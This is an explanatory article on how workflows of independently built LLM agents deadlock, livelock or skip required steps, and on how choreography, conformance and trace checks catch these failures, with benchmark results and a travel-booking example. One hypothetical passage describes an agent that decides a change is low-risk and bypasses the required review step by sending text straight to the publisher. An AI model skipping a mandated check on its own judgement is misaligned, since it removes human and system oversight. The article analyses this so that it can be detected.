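# Deadlocks and skipped steps in workflows of independently built AI agents, and whether choreography checks can detect them

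## How agents that work alone can fail together

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue text, and an LLM agent is a program in which an LLM chooses each action, such as sending a message, calling a tool or stopping. Developers increasingly connect several agents so that one agent's output becomes the next one's input. A workflow is a set of steps that agents, tools or people carry out together to complete a task. Even when every agent passes its own tests, a workflow can stall because its members are waiting for one another, or finish without a required step. Engineers encountered both failures in business processes and computer networks long before LLMs existed, and developed methods for checking separately built programs against one agreed protocol.

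The simplest way to connect models is a chain. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes prompt chaining, in which each model call processes the output of the previous one and the developer can place a programmed check between any two steps. (The guide uses "workflow" for systems that follow predefined code paths and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. In the wider sense, an agent can be one participant in a workflow.) A check between two steps requires someone who can see both of them. A developer who writes the whole chain can, but if three teams or companies each contribute an agent, perhaps nobody can. NIST, the US standards agency, now treats interoperability among agents as a condition for their adoption.

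### Orchestration and choreography

In orchestration, one central component tells each participant when to act. A choreography has no such component. Instead, a global description specifies which messages the participants exchange and in what order, and each participant follows its own part. In *Web Services Orchestration and Choreography*, Peltz (2003) made this distinction for web services, the programs that companies offer one another over a network. He wrote that orchestration always represents control from one party's perspective, while choreography tracks the message sequences among several parties.

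The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) turned this idea into a technical contract. W3C's *Web Services Choreography Description Language Version 1.0* (2005) describes two companies whose analysts agree on the messages and their order. One company then implements its part in a business process language, the other in Java or .NET. Neither hands control of its processes to the other, which companies are often unwilling to do. The primer to the language, W3C's *Web Services Choreography Description Language* (2006), adds that a set of descriptions of single services does not describe the whole system, which matters just as much for agents. Each description lists what a service offers, possibly in what sequence, but not how its steps depend on those of other services.

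According to *InconLens* (2026), centralised systems are among the most widely used designs for LLM agents. In these systems, an orchestrator splits up the request, assigns the parts to worker agents, monitors progress and decides when to stop, so it keeps a global view. The term "orchestration" is now used more loosely. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) applies it to centralised, distributed and hybrid systems, although the distributed kind is closer to what process researchers call choreography. A central orchestrator is a fine solution where every party accepts one, but coordination is harder without one.

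### A publishing workflow as three state machines

Suppose, for example, that three teams each build one agent. Drafter writes a text and sends it to Checker as a "draft". Checker sends either "revise" to Drafter or "cleared" to Publisher. If Drafter receives "revise", it sends Checker a new draft. If Publisher receives "cleared", it puts the text online and sends "published" to Drafter.

To reason about this exactly, theorists model each agent as a state machine that sends and receives messages. *Decision Problems for Global Protocol Specifications* (Li, 2025) gives a version that fits well. Each transition either sends a message to a named agent or receives one from a named agent. A FIFO channel runs from each agent to every other agent and delivers messages in the order they were sent, so three agents have six channels. A sender puts its message in the channel and continues without waiting.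 The network may delay messages but never loses or duplicates them. A configuration consists of the current state of every agent and the contents of every channel. It is final if every agent is in a state where it may stop and all channels are empty.

In the agreed protocol, Drafter sends "draft" and then waits. On "revise" from Checker it returns to writing, and on "published" from Publisher it stops. Publisher starts up for this one document, waits for "cleared", sends "published" and stops. Checker waits for a draft, decides, sends its verdict and goes back to waiting. It is a standing service with many clients, so its waiting state counts as a state where it may stop. (That small decision will matter below.)

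Checker's verdict is an internal choice, which means that one participant decides alone and the others learn of the decision only through later messages. Drafter faces an external choice, because the message it receives determines which of two ways it continues. BPMN, a widely used standard for process diagrams, has a symbol for each kind of choice. *Collaboration vs. Choreography Conformance in BPMN* (Corradini, Morichetta and colleagues, 2020) uses an exclusive gateway where a customer decides about a travel offer and an event-based gateway where the booking system waits for the answer.

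Agents that work alone can fail together when one needs information that only another has. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) gives an example in which agent A tosses a coin repeatedly, and agent B must perform one step per round for as long as the coin shows heads. Only A sees the tosses, so no version of B can perform the right number of steps unless A sends it a signal in every round.

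### A circular wait

The publishing agreement does not specify whether "cleared" contains the text. Publisher's team reads it as permission only, so its agent receives "cleared" and then waits for Drafter to send the final text, since Drafter owns the text and has the latest version. Drafter's team follows the list of messages literally, so its agent sends a draft and then waits for "revise" or "published", because the list contains nothing else for it. Both readings are sensible. The following happens when Checker approves the first draft.

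| Event | Drafter | Checker | Publisher | In the channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ready to send | waits for a draft | waits for "cleared" | nothing |
| Drafter sends "draft" | waits for "revise" or "published" | waits for a draft | waits for "cleared" | "draft" |
| Checker receives "draft" | waits for "revise" or "published" | decides | waits for "cleared" | nothing |
| Checker sends "cleared" | waits for "revise" or "published" | waits for a draft | waits for "cleared" | "cleared" |
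| Publisher receives "cleared" | waits for "revise" or "published" | waits for a draft | waits for the text from Drafter | nothing |

After the last event no agent has anything to send and no channel has anything to deliver. Drafter waits for Publisher and Publisher waits for Drafter. This is a deadlock, in Li's definition a configuration that is not final and has no transition leading out of it. (Agents can also deadlock over a shared resource, such as a file that one of them has locked, but messages alone are enough.)

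Neither team's tests would have caught this failure, because each test supplies the message that the real partner never sends. Publisher's team tests it alone by sending it a "cleared" message and a text, and the text appears online. Drafter's team tests it alone by sending it a "published" message, and Drafter stops as it should.

The standards for 5G mobile networks suggest that careful engineering and a proper written standard don't prevent this. They define the format of each message formally but describe the handling of messages in prose, and different vendors build the components. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats such a standard as an incomplete set of communicating state machines. A complete standard would allow exactly one next state for each reachable state and message that can arrive in it. The paper calls it a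 gap when the standard allows no next state, and a fork when it allows two or more. The researchers used a language model to search 36 procedures and obtained 197 candidates, of which two domain experts accepted 185. Sixty findings made two independent implementations behave observably differently. In one case, a legal command containing one outdated session number ends a single session on one implementation and cuts the device's entire connection on the other. The paper counts divergences rather than deadlocks, and most are cases such as one side accepting what the other rejects. But they have the same origin as the problem in the publishing example, where the agreement has no rule for how the text reaches Publisher.

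Systems that each work alone can also fail when they are connected. *Safe Composition of CFSM Systems via Partial Gateways* (Barbanera, 2026) studies how to join two systems of communicating machines by replacing one participant in each with a gateway that forwards messages to the other system. If both systems are free of deadlock, the joined system is too, provided the forwarding plan is also free of deadlock. Further conditions apply when the gateways forward only some of the messages. In one counterexample, a gateway can either wait for a forwarded message or send a different message. If it sends its own while the forwarded message is already on its way, the forwarded message may stay in its channel forever, as what the literature calls an orphan message. In the publishing example, nobody had checked the connection between the agents.

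### Busy without progress

Suppose both teams have now settled the matter of the text, but Checker returns "revise" every time, perhaps because Drafter keeps repairing one fault and introducing another. This is a livelock, where participants keep acting but the workflow makes no progress. *Correct implementation of agent interaction protocols* (Bergenti, Egidi and colleagues, 2025) defines freedom from livelock as a guarantee that a participant waiting for a message eventually gets it. This workflow lacks that guarantee because Publisher never receives the "cleared" message it is waiting for.

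Authors differ slightly on where to draw the line between an endless run and a deadlock. Li accepts an endless run as complete, so a Checker that can only answer "revise" causes no deadlock by her definition. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (2025) calls a system deadlock-free if every partial execution can still reach an accepting end, so a system with the same Checker is not deadlock-free. A Checker that could approve a draft but in practice never does causes no deadlock under either definition, and this is arguably the more realistic case when a language model fills the role.

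The usual remedy is a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of iterations, which Anthropic says developers commonly give agents. But if Drafter's team adds a limit of five rounds without telling the other teams, Drafter stops after the fifth "revise" while Publisher keeps waiting for a "cleared" message that will never arrive, so the livelock becomes a deadlock. The protocol should therefore include both the limit and a message for giving up. In one of Li's examples, two bidders haggle over how to split the price of a book, and the protocol requires each new bid to exceed the bidder's last one, which guarantees that the haggling ends.

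### A run that ends well without its check

The other failure is a skipped step, which is a step that the protocol requires but that is missing from a run, whether or not the run ends normally. Suppose Drafter can send messages directly to Publisher. Drafter corrects a single typing error, decides that the change is low-risk, and sends the new draft straight to Publisher, whose team built it to accept text from any agent it knows. Publisher puts the text online and sends "published". Drafter receives the message and stops. All channels are now empty, Drafter and Publisher have finished, and Checker is still in its waiting state. By every definition so far, the run has ended normally, even though Checker never checked the text.

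Each agent's behavior is again reasonable on its own. Drafter spares the reviewer trivial corrections, as a considerate colleague would, and Publisher's leniency follows an old maxim of internet engineering, "be liberal in what you accept". Dang and colleagues remark that this maxim often masked flaws in specifications, and it does so here. A strict Publisher would read nothing before "cleared", so Drafter's text would sit unread in the channel while Drafter waited for "published" and Publisher waited for "cleared". The workflow would then deadlock instead of skipping a step, which is probably better for whoever operates the system, since people notice a stalled workflow sooner than a missing check.

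A search for deadlocks would not find a problem in the lenient version, because the model allows Checker to stop in its waiting state, so the run ends in a configuration that counts as final. If the model instead required Checker to handle one draft per document, the same run would end in a configuration that is not final, and the search would report it. A deadlock check can therefore catch a skipped step only if someone has already written the obligation to perform that step into the model.

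A missing review is not always a skipped step either. Bollig and colleagues give a workflow in which an agent called Planner decides whether its plan needs a human review. If not, Planner records that it skipped the review and passes the plan on. A run without review is one of the two branches of that protocol, but it violates the publishing agreement. The two cases can't be told apart from the run alone, without the protocol.

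### Three questions to ask

The question of whether such a workflow is correct combines three others, which need different information and can have different answers.

One question is whether separate parties can follow the protocol at all, and it arises before anyone has built an agent. In Li's definition, a protocol is realisable, or implementable, if there are local machines, one per participant, that together produce exactly the behaviour it describes and never deadlock. The publishing protocol is realisable, since the three machines described earlier do this. It would stop being realisable if Checker sent its verdict only to Drafter, and Publisher had to send "published" after a verdict of "cleared" but the run ended after "rejected". Publisher would receive no message in either case, so it couldn't tell whether to publish. If its team built it to publish, it would publish rejected texts,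 and if they built it to wait, it would never publish cleared ones. Changing Publisher alone can't fix this, because the protocol itself needs an extra message from Checker to Publisher. Li's bidders have the same problem if the bidder who never learns the price of the book has to announce that the two bids cover it.

Another check, conformance of models, tests whether the given agents follow the protocol. It requires a description of each agent's possible behaviour. Corradini and colleagues consider organisations that already run their own processes and want to know, before running them together, whether the combination respects the choreography. Both broken publishing systems fail this check, and comparing the agents with the protocol helps locate the faults. In one system the Publisher waits for a text message that the protocol does not contain, and in the other the Drafter sends such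 a message. Formal definitions of conformance differ in how closely a system must match its choreography.

The final question is whether a particular run followed the protocol. This is trace conformance, where a trace is the sequence of observable events in one run. Testing it requires no knowledge of the agents' internal workings. W3C's primer calls messages that break the ordering rules "out-of-sequence" and treats them as a conformance error by the services that sent them. In the run with the skipped check, the first event, a text from Drafter to Publisher, is out of sequence, so a message log reveals the fault immediately.

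A log of the deadlock contains "draft", then "cleared", and nothing more. Both events are correct and in the right order, and they also begin every successful run in which Checker approves the first draft. The only sign of trouble is that no further events appear, and without a time limit nobody can tell a deadlocked workflow from a slow one. The livelock is even harder to see in a log, because "draft" and "revise" may alternate any number of times in a correct run. Checks on traces are therefore good at detecting skipped steps but poor at detecting deadlocks and livelocks. They also cover only the runs that took place, so if Drafter bypasses Checker for one document in 200, the other 199 traces show no error.

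### When the participant is a language model

All this applies to ordinary programs. Two things change with language models, and both mostly affect the second question, whether the given agents follow the protocol.

First, the choices are not written down. In a conventional Drafter, the decision to bypass Checker would be a condition in the code, where a reviewer or a tool could find it. In an LLM agent, the model makes the "low-risk" judgement while it runs. The prompt may not mention bypassing Checker, or may even forbid it, but the model could still do it because the prompt is only an input and doesn't define the agent's transitions.

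Second, the choices vary between runs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. On a similarity scale where 1 means that all ten runs called the same tools in the same order, the average was 0.87, with 0.89 for clearly specified tasks and 0.79 for deliberately vague ones. Depending on the model, ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences. This variation matters for a choreography because agents typically send messages to each other through tool calls. Runs were also correct more often where the sequences were most alike (90.2%, against 61.2% elsewhere), while differences in the arguments of the calls hardly mattered.

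The models date from 2024 and 2025 and ran at a temperature of 1.0, the default for most providers, which leaves a good deal to chance. Current models may well be steadier. Even at temperature zero, though, an agent's behavior can vary. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that small differences in what tools return can send an agent down another path, and that rounding in the arithmetic and variation in the hardware can have the same effect even when the history is identical. They trained models with a reward for consistency and reduced the variation in task progress in seven of eight settings, by as much as half on one benchmark. That is useful, but consistency is independent of correctness, as they also stress, so a Drafter that bypasses Checker every time is still perfectly consistent.

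A cautious way to draw the state machine of such an agent is to treat every decision of the model as an internal choice that can go any way at any time. Bollig and colleagues do something close to this. They treat each model call as an opaque function and prove what they can about the messages around it, without guaranteeing anything about what it returns. An analysis of this kind may report failures that the real agent would hardly ever produce, and it works only if the list of options is complete. A modeller who reads only Drafter's prompt will write down one outgoing message, "draft" to Checker, and miss the direct line to Publisher, which appears in the list of tools that Drafter can call.

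## Language models at the dining philosophers' table

The deadlock in the publishing workflow is a made-up example. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measures how often real language models deadlock when each chooses without seeing what the others are choosing. Its agents compete for shared resources instead of waiting for messages, but they get stuck in the same way, each waiting for the next in a circle.

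The benchmark is based on an old puzzle. In the version that Dijkstra (1971) gave in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat spaghetti. If all five pick up their left forks at the same time, no forks remain and each philosopher waits for the one on the right.

*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) lists four conditions that hold in every deadlock of this kind. Only one task at a time can use a resource, tasks keep what they have while they wait for more, nothing can take a resource from the task holding it, and the waiting tasks form a circle in which each holds a resource the next one needs, called a circular wait. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock.

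### The rules of the benchmark

In DPBench, the same language model plays every philosopher. At each timestep, a philosopher chooses one of four actions: grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release any forks it holds, or wait. It can see whether its own two forks are free but can't see the rest of the table. A philosopher with both forks eats, puts them down automatically and is immediately hungry again. The standard prompt describes the danger of deadlock and includes instructions to avoid it, maximize the group's total meals and share them fairly. In simultaneous mode, all philosophers decide from the same snapshot of the table. In sequential mode, they decide one after another, and each sees the result of the earlier moves.

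The benchmark counts an episode as a deadlock if a circular wait forms, with every philosopher hungry and holding exactly one fork, or if the group runs out of time after 30 timesteps. Neither case is quite a deadlock by Li's definition, because even philosophers in a circular wait could still release their forks. The benchmark ends the episode as soon as the circular wait forms, on the assumption that no philosopher would release a fork, although a model might have done so a moment later.

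### Five models and a random baseline

With five philosophers and no messages, the deadlock rates were as follows (95% intervals in brackets).

| Agents | Episodes per mode | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
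| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random choices | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

In simultaneous mode, every model deadlocked more often than agents that acted at random, although for GPT-5.2 the difference could easily be chance. But groups of GPT-5.2, Claude or Grok agents ate about 0.45 meals per timestep, while groups of random agents ate about 0.30. Gemini and Llama did worse than the random agents on both measures.

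In a transcript from an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5.2 plays three philosophers. One reasons, "I'll follow a consistent order and pick up my right fork first", and the other two reason in nearly the same words. Following a consistent order is a standard way to prevent deadlock, but all the philosophers must use the same ordering of the forks. "My right fork" means a different fork in each seat, so the three agents created the circular wait they were trying to prevent.

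Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute Claude's 60% in sequential mode to a different cause, a strong tendency to wait when taking turns, and suggest that a prompt against waiting would probably help. If every philosopher waits, the forks stay on the table and no circular wait forms, so this failure is closer to a livelock than to a deadlock.

The sequential figures need some caution because the time limit can't have worked quite as described. The random agents averaged about 1.4 meals per 30 timesteps in this mode, so most of the five philosophers never ate, but none of those episodes counts as a deadlock. Groups that followed a fixed grabbing order in simultaneous mode ate 0.733 meals per timestep, or 22 meals in 30 timesteps, and they also count as successes. Evidently some groups could run out of time without penalty. The circular-wait criterion is clearer, and the simultaneous results probably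 depend less on the time limit.

### Why copies get stuck

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no deterministic program can guarantee a meal if the philosophers are exact copies who start in the same state and have no central helper. Suppose a scheduler lets each philosopher take one action in turn each round. If the table looks the same from every seat at the start of a round, it still does at the end. If one philosopher had both forks at the end of a round, all of them would, which is impossible because there are only as many forks as philosophers.

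In their solution, each philosopher picks a side at random, waits for that fork and takes it. If the other fork is free, the philosopher takes it too and eats, and otherwise puts the first one back and picks a side at random again. With probability one somebody eventually eats, though an individual philosopher may still starve. This makes the random baseline's good result less surprising. Language models also vary from run to run, and DPBench used a temperature of 0.7 in its first experiments, but that variation does little to prevent deadlock if a model nearly always reaches the same conclusion. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), which is about agents that overload a shared resource because they reason alike, describes unpredictability as "a safety mechanism".

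The alternative to chance is to make the philosophers different. Chandy and Misra (1984), in *The Drinking Philosophers Problem*, state the general requirement: to settle a conflict in favour of one process, that process needs some property that distinguishes it from the others. Dijkstra's version of this is to number the forks and have everyone take the lower-numbered one first. He gives a short proof in *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem*. If a philosopher waits forever for fork *p*, its holder must be waiting forever for some fork *q*, and since that holder already has *p*, *q* is greater than *p*. The holder of *q* must be waiting for a still higher number, and so on, but the numbers run out. (He found the trick ugly, because the numbering is arbitrary.)

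A distinguishing label does not help by itself, however. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of a model to collect eight balls in ten steps, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. At temperature zero the agents never finished, and naming one "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference. They did better when instructed to work out from the scene how the team should divide the work and then take the part that fit their role. Over the whole benchmark, which also includes targets that agents must choose together, agents given this instruction succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other.

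### What changed the outcome

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the setup, mostly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often. All of these runs are simultaneous.

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.15 |
| One message round | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.14 |
| Three message rounds | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.56 |
| Five message rounds | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.53 |
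| Grab-order prompt | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.73 |
| Symmetry-breaking prompt | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.28 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.59 |
| Prompt without any goals | 20 | 100% (83.9–100) | 0 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.11 |

The grab-order prompt is an instruction for even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. A circular wait requires all philosophers to hold the fork on the same side, so it can't form if everyone obeys. The symmetry-breaking prompt is a vaguer instruction to wait a turn or two now and then, especially early on. It prevented deadlock just as well, but the group ate less than half as much. The prompt to predict the neighbours also includes advice to wait if everyone is likely to grab at once, so its success may come more from that advice than from any prediction.

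The results on messages are perhaps the most useful for workflows. In the one-round condition, a philosopher sends a message together with its action, so its neighbours read the message a timestep too late. With three or five rounds, the philosophers talk before acting. The experiment therefore changes both the amount of talk and its timing, and it has no condition with a single exchange before acting, which would separate the two. Messages also don't bind the philosophers, whose stated intentions matched their actions 76.2% of the time. Anyone who checked the agents' announced plans instead of their actions would be wrong about roughly one move in four.

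Deadlock was less common at the larger table, although the rules were the same. One philosopher who acts differently from the others is enough to prevent a circular wait, and a table of ten has more philosophers who might do so. Giving the agents a memory of the last three or five timesteps made no detectable difference.

### Does the protocol decide?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model, determines the outcome. The evidence is good for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its deadlock rate fell from 90% to 0%, a drop far too large to be explained by small samples, even though 0 deadlocks in 20 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to 16%.

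That claim is too general. Under the same protocol, the five models' rates ranged from 25% to 90%. Taking turns brought the rate to zero for three of them but not for Grok or Claude. One round of messages barely changed Gemini's rate, while Llama's went from 76.7% to 93.3% (with overlapping intervals). The successful prompts were tried only on Gemini. Advice to wait more often might well harm Claude's performance, since Claude already waited too much.

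The grab-order result is also narrower than its 20 episodes suggest. Meals and fairness were the same in every run, so Gemini probably played essentially the same game 20 times. This is good evidence that the model can follow an explicit rule, but weak evidence about coordination without one. Somebody who could see the whole table had already solved the problem and put the solution into every seat's prompt. Three teams that build their agents separately have nobody to do this, so their agents would share a rule only if the teams agreed on a protocol first.

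The conclusion is also limited to deadlocks over shared resources, such as forks. In the publishing workflow, neither Drafter nor Publisher held anything the other wanted, so there were no resources to number, and a coin toss would not have produced the missing text. Fixing that deadlock requires adding a message to the agreement. Deadlock rates for agents that pass messages need separate experiments. DPBench can't measure skipped steps, because its environment doesn't let a philosopher eat without both forks.

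### Newer models at the same table

Newer models have replaced all five. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested some of the successors, again with copies of one model in every seat. The philosophers took turns in a shuffled order for five rounds, and each could see who held its forks. This study counted only a circular wait as a deadlock. In 30 episodes per model with five philosophers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53.3%.

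The rules, tools and prompts differ too much to conclude that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5.2, which never deadlocked in DPBench's sequential mode without messages. But GPT-5.4's result does undermine the idea that taking turns is a safe remedy on its own. Larger tables again seem to have helped. GPT-5.4's average score, which consists mainly of one point for avoiding deadlock, rose from 0.454 with five philosophers to 0.965 with fifteen.

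The same experiment shows that a model can have a low deadlock rate without completing the task. The small model Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 16.7% of episodes, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of its philosophers ever ate. Another small model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, got a perfect score because the software could not read any of its tool calls, so it never took any action.

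### Agents that are not copies

All these tests use identical agents, whereas the agents in a workflow across several companies may run on different models. This could help them share forks, since differences between agents break the symmetry. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of a model do well in games where both must make the same choice, but tend to make the same choice even when they must differ. Different models might have the opposite problem and fail to agree when they need to.

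Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Without a prior agreement about the light, removing the wall is the best choice and guarantees 5 points. Instead, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice used "on" to mean cat, GPT-5.2 as Bob took it to mean dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. Gemini coordinated well with itself but poorly with other models. This resembles the publishing workflow, where two teams each gave "cleared" a different but sensible meaning.

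Telling a model that its partner is an identical copy did not fix this. The share of cases in which GPT-5.2 removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%, apparently because it relied on a shared convention that did not exist. Results for newer models were mixed. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

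Hayler and colleagues had more success when they gave every agent the same short text of general coordination principles. The agents then consistently chose to remove the wall. The two developers do not need to see each other's agents for this to work, but both must have adopted the same text beforehand.

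## Six ways to assemble a travel-booking process

In business software, the parties can all adopt a choreography as their shared text beforehand, and they often bring processes they built for other purposes. Corradini and colleagues designed their conformance check for this situation, and their travel-booking example is small enough to work through completely.

They imagine that a neutral organisation writes the choreography and publishes it, perhaps as a PDF. Each company that wants to take part then proposes a process for one role. Once every role has a candidate, somebody runs the check, and the participants start working together only if it passes.

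### The protocol and the candidates

BPMN has separate diagrams for the agreement and for the participants. A choreography diagram consists of message exchanges, each drawn as a box that names the exchange, its sender and its receiver. It doesn't show what happens inside a participant. A collaboration diagram gives each participant a frame, called a pool, which contains that participant's tasks and decisions. Arrows between the pools represent messages. A diagram of only one participant's part is called a process diagram.

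In the booking choreography, a customer logs in to a booking system, requests an itinerary and receives a proposal in reply. The customer then sends either "abort", which ends the process, or "book". After "book", the customer sends "pay" to the bank, the bank sends "confirmation" to the booking system, and the booking system sends "ticket" to the customer. Every complete run therefore has one of two forms:

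- login, request, reply, abort
- login, request, reply, book, pay, confirmation, ticket

The bank has one candidate, which waits for "pay" and then sends "confirmation". The customer has two, which are identical except that one sends "pay" immediately after "book", while the other first waits for an acknowledgement, "ack", which the choreography does not include.

There are three candidates for the booking system. The plain one sends its proposal and then waits for either "abort" or "book". The acknowledging one does the same but answers "book" with "ack". The guessing one also answers "book" with "ack", but after sending its proposal it chooses which of the two messages to wait for, without any information about the customer's decision. With one candidate for the bank and two for the customer, this makes six combinations.

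### From diagrams to a comparison

The first step is to compose the processes into one diagram, *C*, by connecting each task that sends a message to the task that receives it. Let *out(C)* be the collection of all triples (sender, receiver, message) at the sending elements of *C*, and *in(C)* the same for the receiving elements. The diagram is well-composed if *out(C)* = *in(C)* and no participant sends a message to itself. This test does not depend on message order, so it requires only a list of what each process can send and receive.

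The second step turns the choreography and the collaboration into transition systems, which are graphs of all the states a model can reach, with labelled arrows for the steps between them. Corradini and colleagues represent progress by tokens that move along the lines of the diagram. A state of the choreography is the number of tokens on each line. A state of the collaboration also includes the number of unread messages of each type. These counts do not record arrival order, so a receiver can read a later message first, which a FIFO channel would not allow. If a participant can keep sending while nobody reads, the graph is infinite, and comparing transition systems with unbounded queues is undecidable in general.

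A step has either a visible label, such as "customer → bank: pay", or the label τ (tau), which means it is silent. In the choreography, each exchange is a single visible step. In the collaboration, sending is silent, and the visible step happens only when the receiver reads the message. An exclusive gateway, where a participant makes an internal choice, is a silent step onto one branch. An event-based gateway has no step of its own, because the message the participant reads selects the branch.

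The third step hides messages that occur in the collaboration *C* but not in the choreography *Ch* by replacing their labels with τ. The comparison then uses *C′* = *C* / (*labels(C)* ∖ *labels(Ch)*), where the slash means hiding the labels that follow it. Hiding makes it easier to reuse existing processes, which often exchange more messages than a new choreography lists.

A tool called C4 automates these steps and uses mCRL2, an existing model-checking toolset, to compare the two graphs. According to the tool's own page, University of Camerino's *C4* (2022), the user loads the BPMN files, generates the graphs and selects the kind of equivalence, without needing to know the underlying theory. If the comparison fails, C4 displays a counterexample.

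### Two definitions of conformance

Trace-based conformance compares sequences of visible messages. The notation *p* =*s*⇒ *p′* means that a model in state *p* can produce the sequence *s* and end in state *p′*, with any number of silent steps before, between and after the messages. The choreography and the collaboration conform if the starting states of *Ch* and *C′* can produce exactly the same sequences. Unfinished sequences count too, so "login, request" is a trace of the booking choreography.

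Bisimulation-based conformance also compares what can still happen after each step. Write *p* –*m*→ *p′* for a single step with the visible message *m*. The two models conform if there is a relation *R* that pairs their starting states and satisfies the following conditions for every pair (*p*, *q*) in *R*:

- If *p* –*m*→ *p′*, then *q* =*m*⇒ *q′* for some *q′* such that (*p′*, *q′*) is in *R*.
- If *q* –*m*→ *q′*, then *p* =*m*⇒ *p′* for some *p′* such that (*p′*, *q′*) is in *R*.
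- If one side makes a silent step, the other can make zero or more silent steps so that the resulting states are again in *R*.

The last condition matters most for deadlocks. If a silent decision takes the collaboration into a state from which no further message is possible, the choreography must have a matching state from which no further message is possible either. Otherwise, the comparison fails. Trace-based conformance has no such condition because it checks only which sequences exist somewhere in the graph. Two models that satisfy the bisimulation relation always satisfy the trace relation, but the reverse is not always true.

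### The results

| Case | Customer | Booking system | Well-composed | Trace relation | Bisimulation relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pays immediately | plain | yes | fails | fails |
| 2 | pays immediately | acknowledging | no | – | – |
| 3 | pays immediately | guessing | no | – | – |
| 4 | waits for "ack" | plain | no | – | – |
| 5 | waits for "ack" | acknowledging | yes | passes | passes |
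| 6 | waits for "ack" | guessing | yes | passes | fails |

Three combinations fail at composition. In cases 2 and 3, the booking system sends an "ack" that the customer has no task to receive. In case 4, the customer waits for an "ack" that the plain booking system never sends, so every attempt to book would deadlock. The unwanted "ack" in case 2 would only go unread, which is less serious, but well-composedness rules out both kinds of mismatch.

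Case 1 is less clear, because the paper contradicts itself. One sentence has this combination satisfying the trace relation, while the table has it failing both relations. The definitions settle the matter. After the customer has read the proposal, the following can happen:

| Step | Label | Unread messages |
|---|---|---|
| Customer decides to book | τ | none |
| Customer sends "book" | τ | "book" |
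| Customer sends "pay" | τ | "book", "pay" |
| Bank reads "pay" | customer → bank: pay | "book" |

The visible sequence is "login, request, reply, pay". The choreography can't produce it, because the token reaches the payment task only after the visible "book" step. Both the trace and bisimulation relations therefore fail, as the table shows, and the sentence that contradicts the table is wrong. C4 returned this same sequence as its counterexample, which Corradini and colleagues print later in the paper. The relations do indeed fail because the bank can process the payment before the booking system has read the booking.

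No process gets stuck in this combination, and no message is missing at the end. The booking system eventually reads "book", then "confirmation", and sends the ticket. Whether the order matters depends on the business, but the customer might well object to paying before the booking system has read "book". No redesign of the three processes could enforce the order with the listed messages alone, because before the payment neither the customer nor the bank receives a message showing whether the booking system has read "book". By this definition of conformance, the choreography isn't realisable without an additional message.

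Case 5 adds that message. The customer pays only after receiving "ack", which the booking system sends only after reading "book". Hiding then removes "ack" from the comparison, and the remaining behavior matches the choreography under both relations. Adding "ack" makes the system conform, even though the choreography doesn't list it, because "ack" only restricts the order of the listed messages.

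Case 6 differs from case 5 in a single gateway. The guessing booking system chooses its branch silently, and so does the customer:

| | Booking system waits for "abort" | Booking system waits for "book" |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sends "abort" | ends normally | booking system waits forever |
| Customer sends "book" | both wait forever | continues to the ticket |

When the guesses match, the system produces exactly the sequences of case 5. When they don't, the system deadlocks and the visible sequence stops after "login, request, reply", which is also the beginning of every successful run. The deadlock therefore doesn't change the set of traces, so the trace relation holds. The bisimulation relation fails because the stuck system can't produce another message, while the choreography can always continue with "abort" or "book" after the reply.

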